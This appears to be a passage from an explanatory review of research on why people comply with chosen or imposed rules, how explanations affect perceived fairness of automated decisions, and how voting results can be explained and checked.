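Two things accounted for roughly 80% of the differences in compliance between the groups. People whose own vote had not counted as they cast it were about 10 points less likely to comply. People were also about 3 points less likely to comply for every 10 points by which they thought the corruption had distorted the vote. They had to guess at the distortion because nobody told them how many votes had been lost. When poorer voters were excluded, 53% of participants' answers implied a distortion of more than 10 points, while the true figure was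 3. The corruption never changed which rule won. An accurate count of the lost votes might have calmed some of these suspicions, but the experiment didn't test that. The loss of a vote also wasn't always random. Participants in two of the groups chose whether to pay or sell, and those who gave up their vote may have cared less about the rule.

The "don't give" rule worked about equally well however the researchers introduced it (an average difference of 1 point, p = 0.82). People did not have to give up any tickets to follow it, and Apffelstaedt and Freundt found that they followed it largely because they expected others to.

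They could test this because they had randomly shown each participant a sample of five earlier players in which either four or only two had given. Seeing the generous sample lowered expected compliance with "don't give" by 13 points and people's own compliance by 11. It also raised expected compliance with the "give" rule by 13 points, but had no detectable effect on people's own compliance with it. People who expected others to follow "give" followed it more often themselves, but something other than the expectation seems to explain the correlation, such as a tendency to assume that others are like oneself.

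This is only weak evidence against contingent consent. A ticket given to a stranger is worth the same to that stranger whatever the other participants do, whereas a tax or a shared resource depends on most people contributing. Nobody in the experiment saw whether others were complying, so a cascade like the one among the ten payers could not start. If corruption lowered compliance by 11 points without anyone seeing others refuse, a real town might lose more once people did see it.

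### Who chose the rule and who enforces it

Comparing chosen rules with imposed ones is difficult because groups that vote for a rule contain more people who like it, and those people might have followed it anyway. In a 2010 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, groups voted on whether to fine people who exploited a cooperative partner. The software sometimes overrode the vote and introduced or withheld the fine at random, so the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine. The fine produced more cooperation when the vote had decided it. Apffelstaedt and Freundt point out that experiments of this kind measure cooperation under an institution that changes people's incentives. Their own experiment removed penalties so that compliance was voluntary.

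The same seems to hold for people who enforce rules. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) reports an experiment in Uganda in which people contributed more to a common good under leaders they had elected than under leaders picked by lottery. An election may also select people the group already trusted, so the extra contributions may not all come from having had a vote.

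An unelected authority can gain or lose support through the way it works. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015) had participants play citizens who contributed to a common pot, and an authority who could pick one of them to punish. The other citizens could then help or hinder the authority, and the researchers used this behavior to measure *perceived legitimacy*. When citizens could observe the authority's decisions well, they were more willing to help an authority on a fixed salary than one that kept the penalties it collected, even after the researchers controlled for the citizens' own financial interests. Less transparency reduced support for the salaried authority but not for the one that kept the penalties.

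One possible reason is that transparency lets citizens confirm that a salaried official punishes the people who deserve it. An official who earns money from every penalty has a visible motive to punish people whether or not they deserve it, so citizens may distrust that official with or without transparency. If so, transparency helps most when an authority already has good incentives.

Punishment can also reduce support for an authority among people who sympathise with the offender. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* describes an experiment with about 530 participants, in which people led to see the punished act as less wrong considered the punisher less legitimate and said they were less willing to obey. If the town fines a neighbour who refused to pay on principle, the fine may reassure residents who like the fee but alienate the parking resident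 when she hears of it.

*Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier laboratory experiments by the psychologist Daniel DeCaro and his colleagues on groups sharing a resource they could exhaust. Groups accepted and complied with conservation agreements and fines better when they had voted on them or worked them out together. But groups that voted still tended to comply poorly if their votes conflicted or they did not talk openly. In a survey of registered voters in four US states, people who saw the COVID rules as imposed also complied less than people who saw the same rules as democratically chosen, though opponents of a rule may be quicker to call it imposed.

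In the 2024 experiment, 288 students harvested a simulated resource for real money and could penalise each other. Some groups first had to use the penalties without being able to talk, which led to abuse. Once these groups could talk, those without guidance tended to keep their early misconceptions and either abandoned enforcement or set up crude versions of it. Groups given guidance, such as a prompt to discuss whether and why to use penalties, learned from the bad start. They coordinated their penalties, showed more restraint and looked after the resource better.

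Groups that began by talking quickly reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements, but they never learned how enforcement could improve on that. Students who haven't seen penalties go wrong, or seen a need for them, may have little idea what enforcement is for. This suggests that even a rule the group chose needs an explanation, especially for people who missed the discussion.

### Giving way without changing one's mind

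*Conformism of the Minorities*, by Bopp, Schnedler and Vadovič, distinguishes people who go along with a majority because they don't want to spoil things for everyone else from people whom the majority has persuaded. In a laboratory in Paderborn, 216 participants in groups of three faced seven choices, such as dark or milk chocolate, one of two lotteries, or whether a jar contained more than 14 euros. For each choice, participants first stated a preference privately and then voted in a new group. After seeing the result, they could stick to their original choice or switch to the majority's. They then voted on the same choice in another new group.

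In that last vote, a participant whom the majority had persuaded should keep her new choice, while one who had only given way should return to her old one. Participants who were in the minority and had voted consistently until then switched to the majority in 87 of 268 cases (32%). In 55 of those 87 cases (63%), they switched back in the next group. Participants otherwise changed their vote without new information only about 12% of the time, so random wavering cannot explain most of the switching back.

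Minority members gave way much more often when they had more power. In half the sessions, the computer picked one of the three members' choices at random, so a participant who held out had a one-in-three chance of getting her way. In the other half, she could veto the majority's choice. Without a veto, 17% gave way, compared with 48% with one. Nearly all of the increase came from people who later returned to their original choice (5 cases without a veto and 50 with one). The number who seemed persuaded hardly changed (17 and 15).

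Bopp and colleagues explain this by how fairly the chances are divided. A participant who insists on her own choice in a one-in-three draw takes an equal share of the influence, which is easy to justify, whereas one who insists when she has a veto always wins and the other two always lose. The low-power participants therefore still had a fair share of influence, and the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they have none. The parking resident is closer to having none, since the town will collect the fee from others whether or not she pays.

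The stakes were also small, at about nine euros on average and perhaps a chocolate bar or a postcard, and it is easier to give way on these than on a matter of conscience. Still, the result conflicts with the common worry that a minority given the power to block a decision will block more often. Most of those who gave way voted against the majority at the next opportunity, so a majority that treats compliance as a sign of future support would often be wrong.

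### Putting the condition on the ballot

A voting method can replace the clerk who collected the ten sealed pledges. In *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) designed one called Maximal Partial Consensus, or MaxParC, which counts conditional approvals in a way borrowed from Granovetter. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and each rating is a conditional promise to approve. A voter who rates an option at 80 approves it only if more than 20% of voters, including that voter, approve it, so in a group of ten at least two others must approve. A rating of 0 means never and 100 means always. For each option, the method finds the largest group of voters whose conditions are all met if the whole group approves.

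Each ballot then gives an equal share of the chance of winning to the most widely approved option among those the voter approves. If everyone approves the same compromise, it can win with certainty. Otherwise the method may have to draw the winner at random.

Imagine 100 voters in factions of 55, 25 and 20. Each faction has a favourite that is worth 1 to its members and nothing to the others, and there is a compromise worth 0.8 to everybody. Under majority voting, the 55 can simply elect their favourite. Suppose instead that ballots carry shares of the chance of winning but approvals are unconditional, and that everyone starts by approving the compromise. The faction of 25 can do better by withdrawing its approval. The compromise keeps the other 75 ballots, and the faction's favourite gets a 25% chance:

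0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85

That is more than 0.8, so the faction gains by defecting, and the other factions can reason the same way. Under MaxParC, each voter can rate the compromise at 1, which means "I approve it only if everyone does." If the 25 then withdraw, all the other approvals lapse, every ballot goes back to its own faction's favourite, and the 25 get an expected value of only 0.25, so they do better to stay. Even the faction of 55 would get only 0.55 by withdrawing.

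In simulations of almost three million decisions, one option was certain to win under MaxParC only about 19% of the time. The average voter's satisfaction, on a scale from the worst option to the favourite, was 61%, compared with 67% under most of the majority methods. Heitzig and colleagues propose MaxParC for frequent decisions that are not momentous, where a group that loses one draw can expect to win another. The software carries out voters' promises, so nobody can pledge support and then withhold it, but a town that used the method to set a parking fee would still have to get people to pay.

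The researchers also had 616 people recruited online divide real money in groups of five, using both MaxParC and ordinary plurality voting. Simulated players filled the gaps in about half of the rounds. When participants could choose a method for the last two rounds, 32% chose MaxParC, fewer than the 45% the researchers had predicted for purely self-interested players. Average earnings were nearly the same under both methods, and more than two-thirds of participants agreed that MaxParC was fair. People who found MaxParC difficult were more likely to choose plurality voting, as were those the experiment had placed in the majority more often.

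## Explanations when an algorithm decides about a person

The parking fee applies to everyone, but towns also decide about individuals. Suppose the town offers a discount to people on low incomes, and the parking resident applies for it. Software refuses her application without any official reviewing it, which makes this an *automated decision*. The refusal letter is again one sentence long. She might object that a machine decided about her, or that nobody told her why. A letter that gave reasons would address the second objection, but the town could address the first only by having an official decide the case.

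She encountered both problems in the same letter, so she may not know which one bothers her more. Experiments can separate the two by varying who decides and what reasons people get.

### Where people prefer the machine

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms a human. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much.

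Other researchers soon found exceptions. A 2018 experiment by Lee showed that people's reactions depend on the type of decision. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites two 2019 studies. Logg and colleagues identified conditions under which people prefer an algorithm's judgement, a preference they called *algorithm appreciation*, and Castelo and colleagues found more aversion to algorithms on subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that experts are often more averse than other people.

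Some studies of public decisions also found a preference for automation. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) lists examples from law enforcement (Araujo and colleagues, 2020), university admissions (Marcinkowski and colleagues, 2020) and traffic control (Miller and Keiser, 2021). People may prefer software in these areas because they fear a biased official more than a rigid rule. But most studies of legal decisions find that people consider automated decisions less fair than human ones, and the next experiment found the same for university admissions. So the subject of a decision doesn't determine how people will react to automation.

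### Five letters with the same refusal

Henning and Langenbach recruited 4,250 Germans to match the population by age, gender and education, and showed them three letters in which public authorities refused a request. An Afghan asylum seeker living in a reception centre in Cologne had asked to move to Hamburg, where his sister lived. A mother had asked for a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre near home. A graduate in business psychology had applied for a master's degree in psychology.

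Each participant read one of five versions of the letters. In the asylum seeker's case, they were:

- *No reason*: the letter only told him that the authority had refused his request.
- *Empty reason*: it added that the refusal was based on "the current regulations on the reallocation of asylum seekers".
- *Abstract rule*: it explained that transfers require family reunification or a similarly important reason, and that only spouses and minor children count as family.
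- *Counterfactual reason*: it gave the rule and a change in the facts that would have led to a different result. The authority would have agreed "if your wife or minor child were living in Hamburg".
- *Causal reason*: it gave the rule and explained which facts of his case had led to the refusal. None of the relatives covered by the rule lived in Hamburg, and he had no comparable reason.

Half the participants read letters signed by an official called Meyer. The others read that the decision had been fully automatic, with no human involved. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The table gives the average of the two ratings across all three cases.

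| Letter | Official decided | Software decided | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.6 |
| Empty reason | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.7 |
| Abstract rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual reason | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.2 |
| Causal reason | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.2 |

(Henning and Langenbach's appendix lists the last two automated ratings the other way round, but only this order fits the gains and gaps in their main text.)

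Compared with a letter that gave no reason, a letter with a causal reason raised ratings of automated decisions by 1.22 points, and one with a counterfactual reason raised them by 1.10. Ratings of human decisions rose less, by 0.82 and 0.74. The gap between ratings of human and automated decisions was therefore about 0.2 points with these two letters, compared with at least 0.47 with the other three.

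These participants minded the missing explanation more than the use of software. When the letter gave no reason, replacing the official with software lowered ratings by 0.56 points, while adding a causal reason to the automated letter raised them by more than twice as much. An automated refusal with a causal reason scored higher than a signed refusal with no reason or an empty one. Automation still mattered a little in the daycare case, where people rated the automated decision lower by 0.26 points with a causal reason and by 0.36 with a counterfactual one. In the other two cases the remaining gaps were not significant, although for the asylum seeker they were about 0.2, as large as the average.

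Individual reasons may help automated decisions more than human ones because readers assume that an official has looked at the case but that software has not. A sentence about the applicant's circumstances would correct the assumption about software and only confirm the one about officials. Henning and Langenbach didn't test this explanation.

### What the empty reason achieved

A reference to "the regulations" gives an applicant nothing to check, because an authority that had ignored them could print the same sentence, just as the town could have called a rigged count fair. Yet the reference raised the rating of automated decisions by 0.30 points and that of human decisions by 0.39. Those gains were about a quarter of the gain from a causal reason when software decided, and nearly half when an official did. Some of the benefit of giving reasons therefore doesn't depend on anyone learning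 why the authority decided as it did.

Readers may have been partly justified in responding to the empty reason, because it commits the authority to a claim that somebody could later test in court, and a purely arbitrary decider might avoid making such a claim. Still, an authority that judges its letters only by how fair they seem could give an empty reason and count the letter as a success.

The empty reason also did not narrow the gap between software and officials. The gap was slightly larger than when no reason was given, though the increase could easily be due to chance.

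Information about the rule can also make a refusal look worse. In the university case, the abstract rule did barely better than no reason, and when an official had decided, it did worse than the empty reason. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the rule was too long. It also set the final grade limit at 2.10, and the applicant had a 1.90, which is a better grade in Germany, so readers may have concluded that she qualified. Only the causal and counterfactual letters showed that she was refused because she had only 8 of the 10 required credits in biological and physiological psychology.

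### Causes and counterfactuals

Causal and counterfactual reasons did about equally well overall. This matters because a machine-learning model is often too opaque for anyone to give a causal reason, but its operator can still give a counterfactual one by changing the inputs until the result changes and reporting which changes did it.

A counterfactual can be useful to the applicant, as it was to the graduate who learned that two more credits would have got her in. The asylum seeker learned only that he had no chance, because he couldn't change the fact that his relative was his sister and not his wife. Operators also have to choose which counterfactual to give, since several changes might reverse the same refusal. They could give an innocuous one and leave out another that would reveal an illegal criterion.

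In the daycare case, the causal reason did clearly better than the counterfactual one. The causal letter told the mother that the centres she had chosen were full, while the counterfactual letter told her she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away. Readers may have taken the counterfactual letter as blaming her for reasonably wanting one nearby.

These results come from simple cases with clear criteria and true reasons, and participants judged refusals that affected other people. Someone who has just been refused a daycare place may react differently, and parents did rate that refusal 0.15 points less fair than people without children did.

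### Access to the algorithm or an explanation of it

An authority could open its algorithm to inspection instead of explaining a decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, distinguished this *accessibility* from *explainability*, which means giving people an understandable account of how the algorithm reached its decision. One of the study's two scenarios was a visa refusal, which leaves little room for discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, which takes more judgement.

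Explanations affected trust more than access did. They also increased trust in the human decision-maker to some extent, so a poorly explained algorithm may damage the reputation of the officials who use it. The effects were not robust across the two scenarios, so Grimmelikhuijsen's advice that access alone is not enough is better supported than any prediction about a particular kind of decision.

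Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and confirmed that explanations raise trust, but found that access matters too, according to FORRT's entry on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in an online atlas of replications. The effect of explanations is therefore the more dependable of the two findings.

Neither study measures how much people benefit when a few others have access to an algorithm and inspect it. A programmer at a local newspaper could run a thousand invented applications through the discount software and find that it refuses everyone whose name contains a hyphen. An explanation of the parking resident's case might never reveal that pattern.

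### When more detail makes people worse judges

An explanation with too much information can also reduce trust, as Kizilcec found in a 2016 study of an automated system. But trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, because the decision may be untrustworthy.

In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether explanations help people spot wrong decisions. They asked 8,860 British adults to accept or challenge each of five decisions on invented credit card applications, and paid them for each correct answer. The decision notices, reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), told applicants that they could challenge the decision if they had "a valid, appropriate reason" and that an algorithm had assisted the staff.

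Two of the five decisions were right, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In the first refusal, the algorithm used false data. In the second, it considered only a debt collection record and refused an applicant who earned £180,000. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000. The last two count as errors because they conflicted with the researchers' own predictions about whether the applicants would miss payments.

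Participants saw one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. The second listed only the data the algorithm used, with the importance of each item and whether it helped or hurt the applicant. The third combined features of both, and the fourth added the exact rule, such as accepting applicants with no debt collections and no late payments.

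| Explanation | Right answers, all five cases | Caught the debt record error | Caught the ignored income | Confident they could challenge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 82% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Data the algorithm used | 79% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Combination | 78% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Combination and exact rule | 75% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt more confident but were worse at judging its decisions. They were also more likely to consider the information sufficient (74% to 78%, compared with 62%). Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the logic check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. For example, someone who reads that a debt collection leads to refusal, and sees that the applicant had one, may accept the refusal without questioning the rule.

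When the algorithm had ignored income, only the first notice compared the applicant's income with the average of about £43,000. That comparison may have helped people notice that something was wrong, which could also explain part of the difference. The evidence on the exact rule is cleaner, because the third and fourth notices were otherwise the same. Adding the rule made participants 12 points less likely to catch the debt record error and 5 points less likely to catch the ignored income.

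About 94% of people who saw only the data the algorithm had used noticed when that data was false, compared with 92% of those who saw the full explanation. Everyone saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people judge better with one than without one.

Accurate details can even hide discrimination. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts every Black man who graduates from law school will fail the bar exam and every other graduate will pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. The model was right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive without that comparison.

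The researchers showed eight of its predictions to 83 people in three groups. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. The second also saw the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the actual exam results of similar candidates. The information was true, but it didn't reveal that the model considered only race and gender. People in the third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other groups. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed possible problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the model's rule.

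The sample was small and the model was deliberately absurd, so the effect may be a different size in real systems. But the details would have the same problem there, because a refused applicant sees only her own case, and detecting discrimination requires comparing many.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model could write every refused applicant an individual letter at little cost. If readers respond as Henning and Langenbach's participants did, such letters would make automated decisions seem much fairer. That would be good only if the reasons given were true, and language models can write convincing reasons for either side of a question. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Model-written arguments for or against an answer shifted people's ratings, even though people need little help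 with such questions.

Studies have found mixed results on whether a model's explanations help people make decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. People were fairly good at following correct predictions and ignoring wrong ones when they saw only the prediction, and worse at it when they also saw an explanation.

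In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people did better on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, when they saw a model's explanation. They answered 72.5% correctly with that explanation, 48.5% when they saw only the model's answer, and 55.5% when they saw a human expert's explanation. They also corrected 47.5% of the model's mistakes when they saw its explanation, compared with 27.5% without one.

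The kind of task may explain the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the explanation step by step and find any mistake. A refused applicant usually can't do that, because the letter refers to records, other applicants and a model that she can't see. She is more like the people judging credit decisions, who did worse when they learned more about the logic.

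The quality of the letters might also depend on who receives them. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared models' justifications of decisions about people from different demographic groups and found differences in length, tone, hedging and complexity of language. Better instructions reduced one disparity by 78% to 95% but had no significant effect on the differences in style. If one group regularly got less detailed letters, its members might think the same decision less fair or have less information for challenging it.

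### Adding a human

A town could also put an official back into the process. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) compared this with other safeguards in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two systems for screening applications, eight times each. The systems varied at random in who decided, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human assessment from the start or an independent audit for bias. The table shows how much more often people chose a system with each feature than one without it.

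| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | 29 points |
| AI screens first, human decides among the rest | 26 points |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 16 points |
| Option of a human assessment from the start | 13 points |
| "Meaningful explanation" | 13 points |
| Independent bias audit | 7 points |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 29 points |

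For the job seekers, a human decision-maker counted for about twice as much as an explanation, but they never saw an explanation. They only read that the system would give a "meaningful" one, which is a *transparency cue*, whereas the German participants read the actual reasons. The job seekers were also choosing a system before anyone had judged them. These differences could explain the apparent conflict with the German results. People may care most about who decides when they compare two systems side by side, and most about why once they have been refused, as the resident with the one-sentence letter has.

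Wang and colleagues also tested why people value these safeguards. If people want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it much more when a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejects 10%. People valued it about equally in both cases, with a difference of less than 3 points, and the results for the option of a human assessment were similar. Job seekers may value an appeal as a sign of respect. They may also doubt that appeals work in a system that makes so many mistakes, or suspect that a company that offers appeals makes fewer mistakes than it admits. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

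The preference for a human is even harder to explain as a wish to correct mistakes. When the AI screens applications first, the human sees only the ones that pass and can't help an applicant the AI wrongly rejected. People still liked this arrangement almost as much as having the human decide every case.

The presence of a human does not prove that a system is safe. Wang and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which human reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, and one from 2024 in which human interventions made automated decisions less accurate. An official who approves whatever the software suggests could make the parking resident feel better without changing any result.

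Evidence is mixed, though, on whether human supervision alone makes algorithmic decisions seem fairer. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a loan experiment in which adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people thought the decision was, while explanations and the chance to contest it did. Wang and colleagues think their own results differ because their experiment specified who made the decision. Henning and Langenbach, however, cite a 2023 study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach in which more human oversight of automated public decisions raised perceived fairness.

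### From fair letters to what applicants do

None of the German, British or American experiments measured compliance. Participants rated fairness, judged invented cases or chose between hypothetical systems. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a review of 83 studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that researchers often defined trust incompletely or not at all.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring behaviour. The researchers built a mock version of a system the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In an experiment with 717 people, explaining the procedure, the reasons or both increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions on how to get the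 result a person wanted. The researchers think people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains, which would also account for the success of the empty reason in Germany. These results may not apply to refusals, because accepting a refusal is harder than following a recommendation in a survey.

People may also go along with a system they don't consider legitimate. On average, the American job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy and still intended to apply. A person who needs a job can't avoid every employer that uses AI hiring software, and the parking resident can't apply to another town for her discount.

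A town could measure behaviour by sending different letters at random and counting appeals. If a better letter led to fewer appeals, it might have convinced people who were rightly refused, or it might have discouraged people with a good case, as the exact rule did in the British experiment. To tell these apart, the town would need independent officials to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those of people who never appealed.

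## Explaining and checking the result of a voting or allocation rule

Voters can see every ballot and know the counting rule and still not understand why their side lost. This could happen, for example, when nine neighbours rank three plans for an empty lot.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

They give two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last, a method known as the *Borda rule*:

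A: 4 × 2 = 8

B: (4 × 1) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 12

C: (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7

B wins even though A has the most first places, with four, including the resident's. B also beats each rival head to head, by 5 to 4 against A and 7 to 2 against C. A even loses to C, by 5 to 4, because the five people who didn't put A first all put it last.

A's supporters need different answers depending on their objection. If they suspect a mistake, they can add up the points themselves. If they think the plan with the most first places should win, checking the sums won't help, because they accept the arithmetic but reject the rule. Their view is reasonable, since plurality voting, which counts only first places, would have chosen A. If they suspect that somebody proposed counting points after seeing the ballots, they need proof that the group fixed the rule before anyone voted.

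### When a group has no single reason

Suppose a committee of three decides whether to abolish the parking fee. The members agree to abolish it only if the town can afford to lose the money and traffic would not get worse.

| | Affordable? | No extra traffic? | Abolish the fee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
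| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the town publishes these votes, the resident learns that a majority considered each condition met, yet a majority voted to keep the fee. The majorities contradict each other even though every member was consistent. The chair can't write that the fee stays because the town needs the money or because of traffic, since two of the three members reject each reason. The Swedish students thought a closed meeting was fairer if the decision-makers gave reasons afterwards, but this committee could offer a shared reason only by inventing one, and nobody would notice if it had met in private.

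*Collective agency and positive political theory* (Moen, 2023) describes two ways to resolve this. In a *premise-based procedure*, the committee votes on the two conditions, and the results determine the conclusion. The committee abolishes the fee for reasons that majorities support, but two of its three members think the decision is wrong. In a *conclusion-based procedure*, the committee votes only on the fee. It keeps the fee, as most members want, but has to reject one of the conditions that most of them consider met, and the votes don't show which.

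Moen's historical example is the French constituent assembly of 1789–1791, which had to choose between one legislative chamber and two. It had three factions of roughly equal size. The moderates wanted a stable regime and thought two chambers would stabilise it. The reactionaries agreed that two chambers would do this but didn't want stability, and the radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers wouldn't provide it. The assembly voted only on the conclusion and chose a single chamber, whereas voting on the reasons would have led to two.

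Whoever picks the procedure can therefore pick the result. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group with such a procedure has reasons of its own, which its members need not share. Moen objects that this view hides the individuals who chose the procedure to get what they wanted.

Members can also manipulate the result by misreporting their views. Under the premise-based procedure, the second member could keep the fee in place by falsely voting that abolition is unaffordable. The resident would then wrongly conclude from the published votes that the committee kept the fee because two of its three members believe the town needs the money, when only one does.

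List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always avoid these contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, gives everyone equal weight and treats every question in the same way. Contradictions don't arise if the members' opinions line up along a single dimension, such as left to right, but a town can't count on that. The town can still honestly report that one member voted to keep the fee because of the cost and another because of traffic. The committee as a whole doesn't share either reason, but the report shows the resident that she would need to change only one member's mind on one question.

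### Deriving a result from agreed principles

A's supporters rejected the points rule, so a defence of that rule won't persuade them. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, propose arguing from more basic principles that the audience already accepts. Their *justification* consists of a set of principles and a step-by-step explanation that applies them to the actual ballots. The result must follow from the steps, and every step must be necessary. At least one voting rule must also satisfy all the principles, because contradictory principles imply any result.

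One of their examples has three voters. Two rank the options A, B, C and the third ranks them C, B, A. The argument for A uses three principles:

- If every head-to-head comparison is a tie, all options should tie (*cancellation*). The third ballot is the exact reverse of the second, so these two voters cancel out.
- If only one person votes, that person's favourite should win (*faithfulness*). The remaining voter wants A.
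- If two groups vote separately and have any winners in common, those options should win when the groups vote together (*reinforcement*). A is the only option that wins in both groups, so A wins.

The same approach works on the nine ballots. Two of the A, B, C ballots cancel against the two C, B, A ballots. Three of the five remaining voters put B first, and an option that most voters put first should win. By reinforcement, B wins overall. This argument doesn't use points, so A's supporters can't dismiss it by rejecting the points rule. They would have to reject one of the principles, and might well choose cancellation, which sets aside two of their four ballots. A shorter argument is that B beats every rival head to head and that any such option should win (the *Condorcet principle*). Boixel and Endriss point out that the shortest justification isn't necessarily the best one.

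Their program finds such arguments by assuming that the result is wrong and looking for applications of the principles that contradict this assumption. It has to consider hypothetical elections in which only some people vote, as in the steps above. With three options, each person can vote in six ways or stay out, so three people can produce 7³ − 1 = 342 elections and nine people more than 40 million. For three voters, the program took between 5 and 30 minutes. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) describes a program fast enough for elections of practical interest. It treats identical ballots as interchangeable, starts with arguments about the actual ballots, and considers other elections only if those arguments fail.

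A system that produces arguments on demand could become a tool for defending whatever officials want. Boixel and Endriss tested seven principles on all 216 ways in which three people can rank three options. In 12 of them, the majority preferences form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Their program could justify a three-way tie in these cases but no single winner. In each of the other 204, one option beats both rivals, and the program never found a justification for a different single winner.

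That is reassuring, but the groups were tiny. In general, different sets of principles can justify different winners for the same ballots, although Boixel and Endriss proved that a single set never can. An official who picked the principles after the vote would have some of the power of the person who picks the committee's procedure. Boixel and Endriss describe a safer arrangement, where the group ranks the principles beforehand and accepts whatever result is supported by the best set under that ranking.

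A justification also doesn't show how the officials reached the result, because its principles may differ from those behind the rule they used. But if they publish the anonymised ballots, anyone can check each step of the justification, which nobody could do with the empty reference to "regulations" in the German refusal letters. Ordinary voters may still not find the steps convincing. In the lecture slides *Explainability in Social Choice*, Endriss (2024) concedes that researchers don't yet know what makes such explanations convincing and need careful experiments to find out.

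### Reasons tested on people who lost

*Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) tested a simpler kind of reason, which names measures on which the winner does best. It used six: first places, last places, points, head-to-head wins, the largest number of voters who preferred any one rival to the option, and a count that adds second places, then third places, until some option has a majority. A program keeps the measures on which the winner leads and ranks them by the size of the lead. In the nine-ballot example, B leads on everything except first places. The resident would read that B beats both rivals head to head, that all nine voters put B first or second, and that nobody put it last.

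The 465 American participants each saw how 29 voters ranked three invented cereal brands and took the place of one of them. Their bonus was four times as large if their first choice won as if their third did, and twice as large if their second did, but their first choice never won. The researchers announced the winner without naming the rule. A third of the participants got no explanation, a third got up to three reasons from the program, and the rest got three reasons that other people had written and voted the most convincing.

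Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they were and whether the winner was "rightfully elected". The researchers call the second rating acceptance, but it is closer to *perceived legitimacy*. Both kinds of explanation raised both ratings, by 13% to 22% of the gap between the average without an explanation and the maximum of 5. For example, an average of 3 would have risen to between 3.26 and 3.44. The gain was larger for people whose last choice had won. Only the program's reasons significantly reduced the share of participants who thought another brand should have won.

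Explanations helped most when the winner did not have the most first-place votes, as in the nine-ballot example. When the winner led only on first-place votes, explanations raised acceptance slightly and did not raise satisfaction. Suryanarayana and colleagues suggest that people know plurality voting best, so a winner under that rule needs little justification. Explanations did help, though, when the winner led on all six measures.

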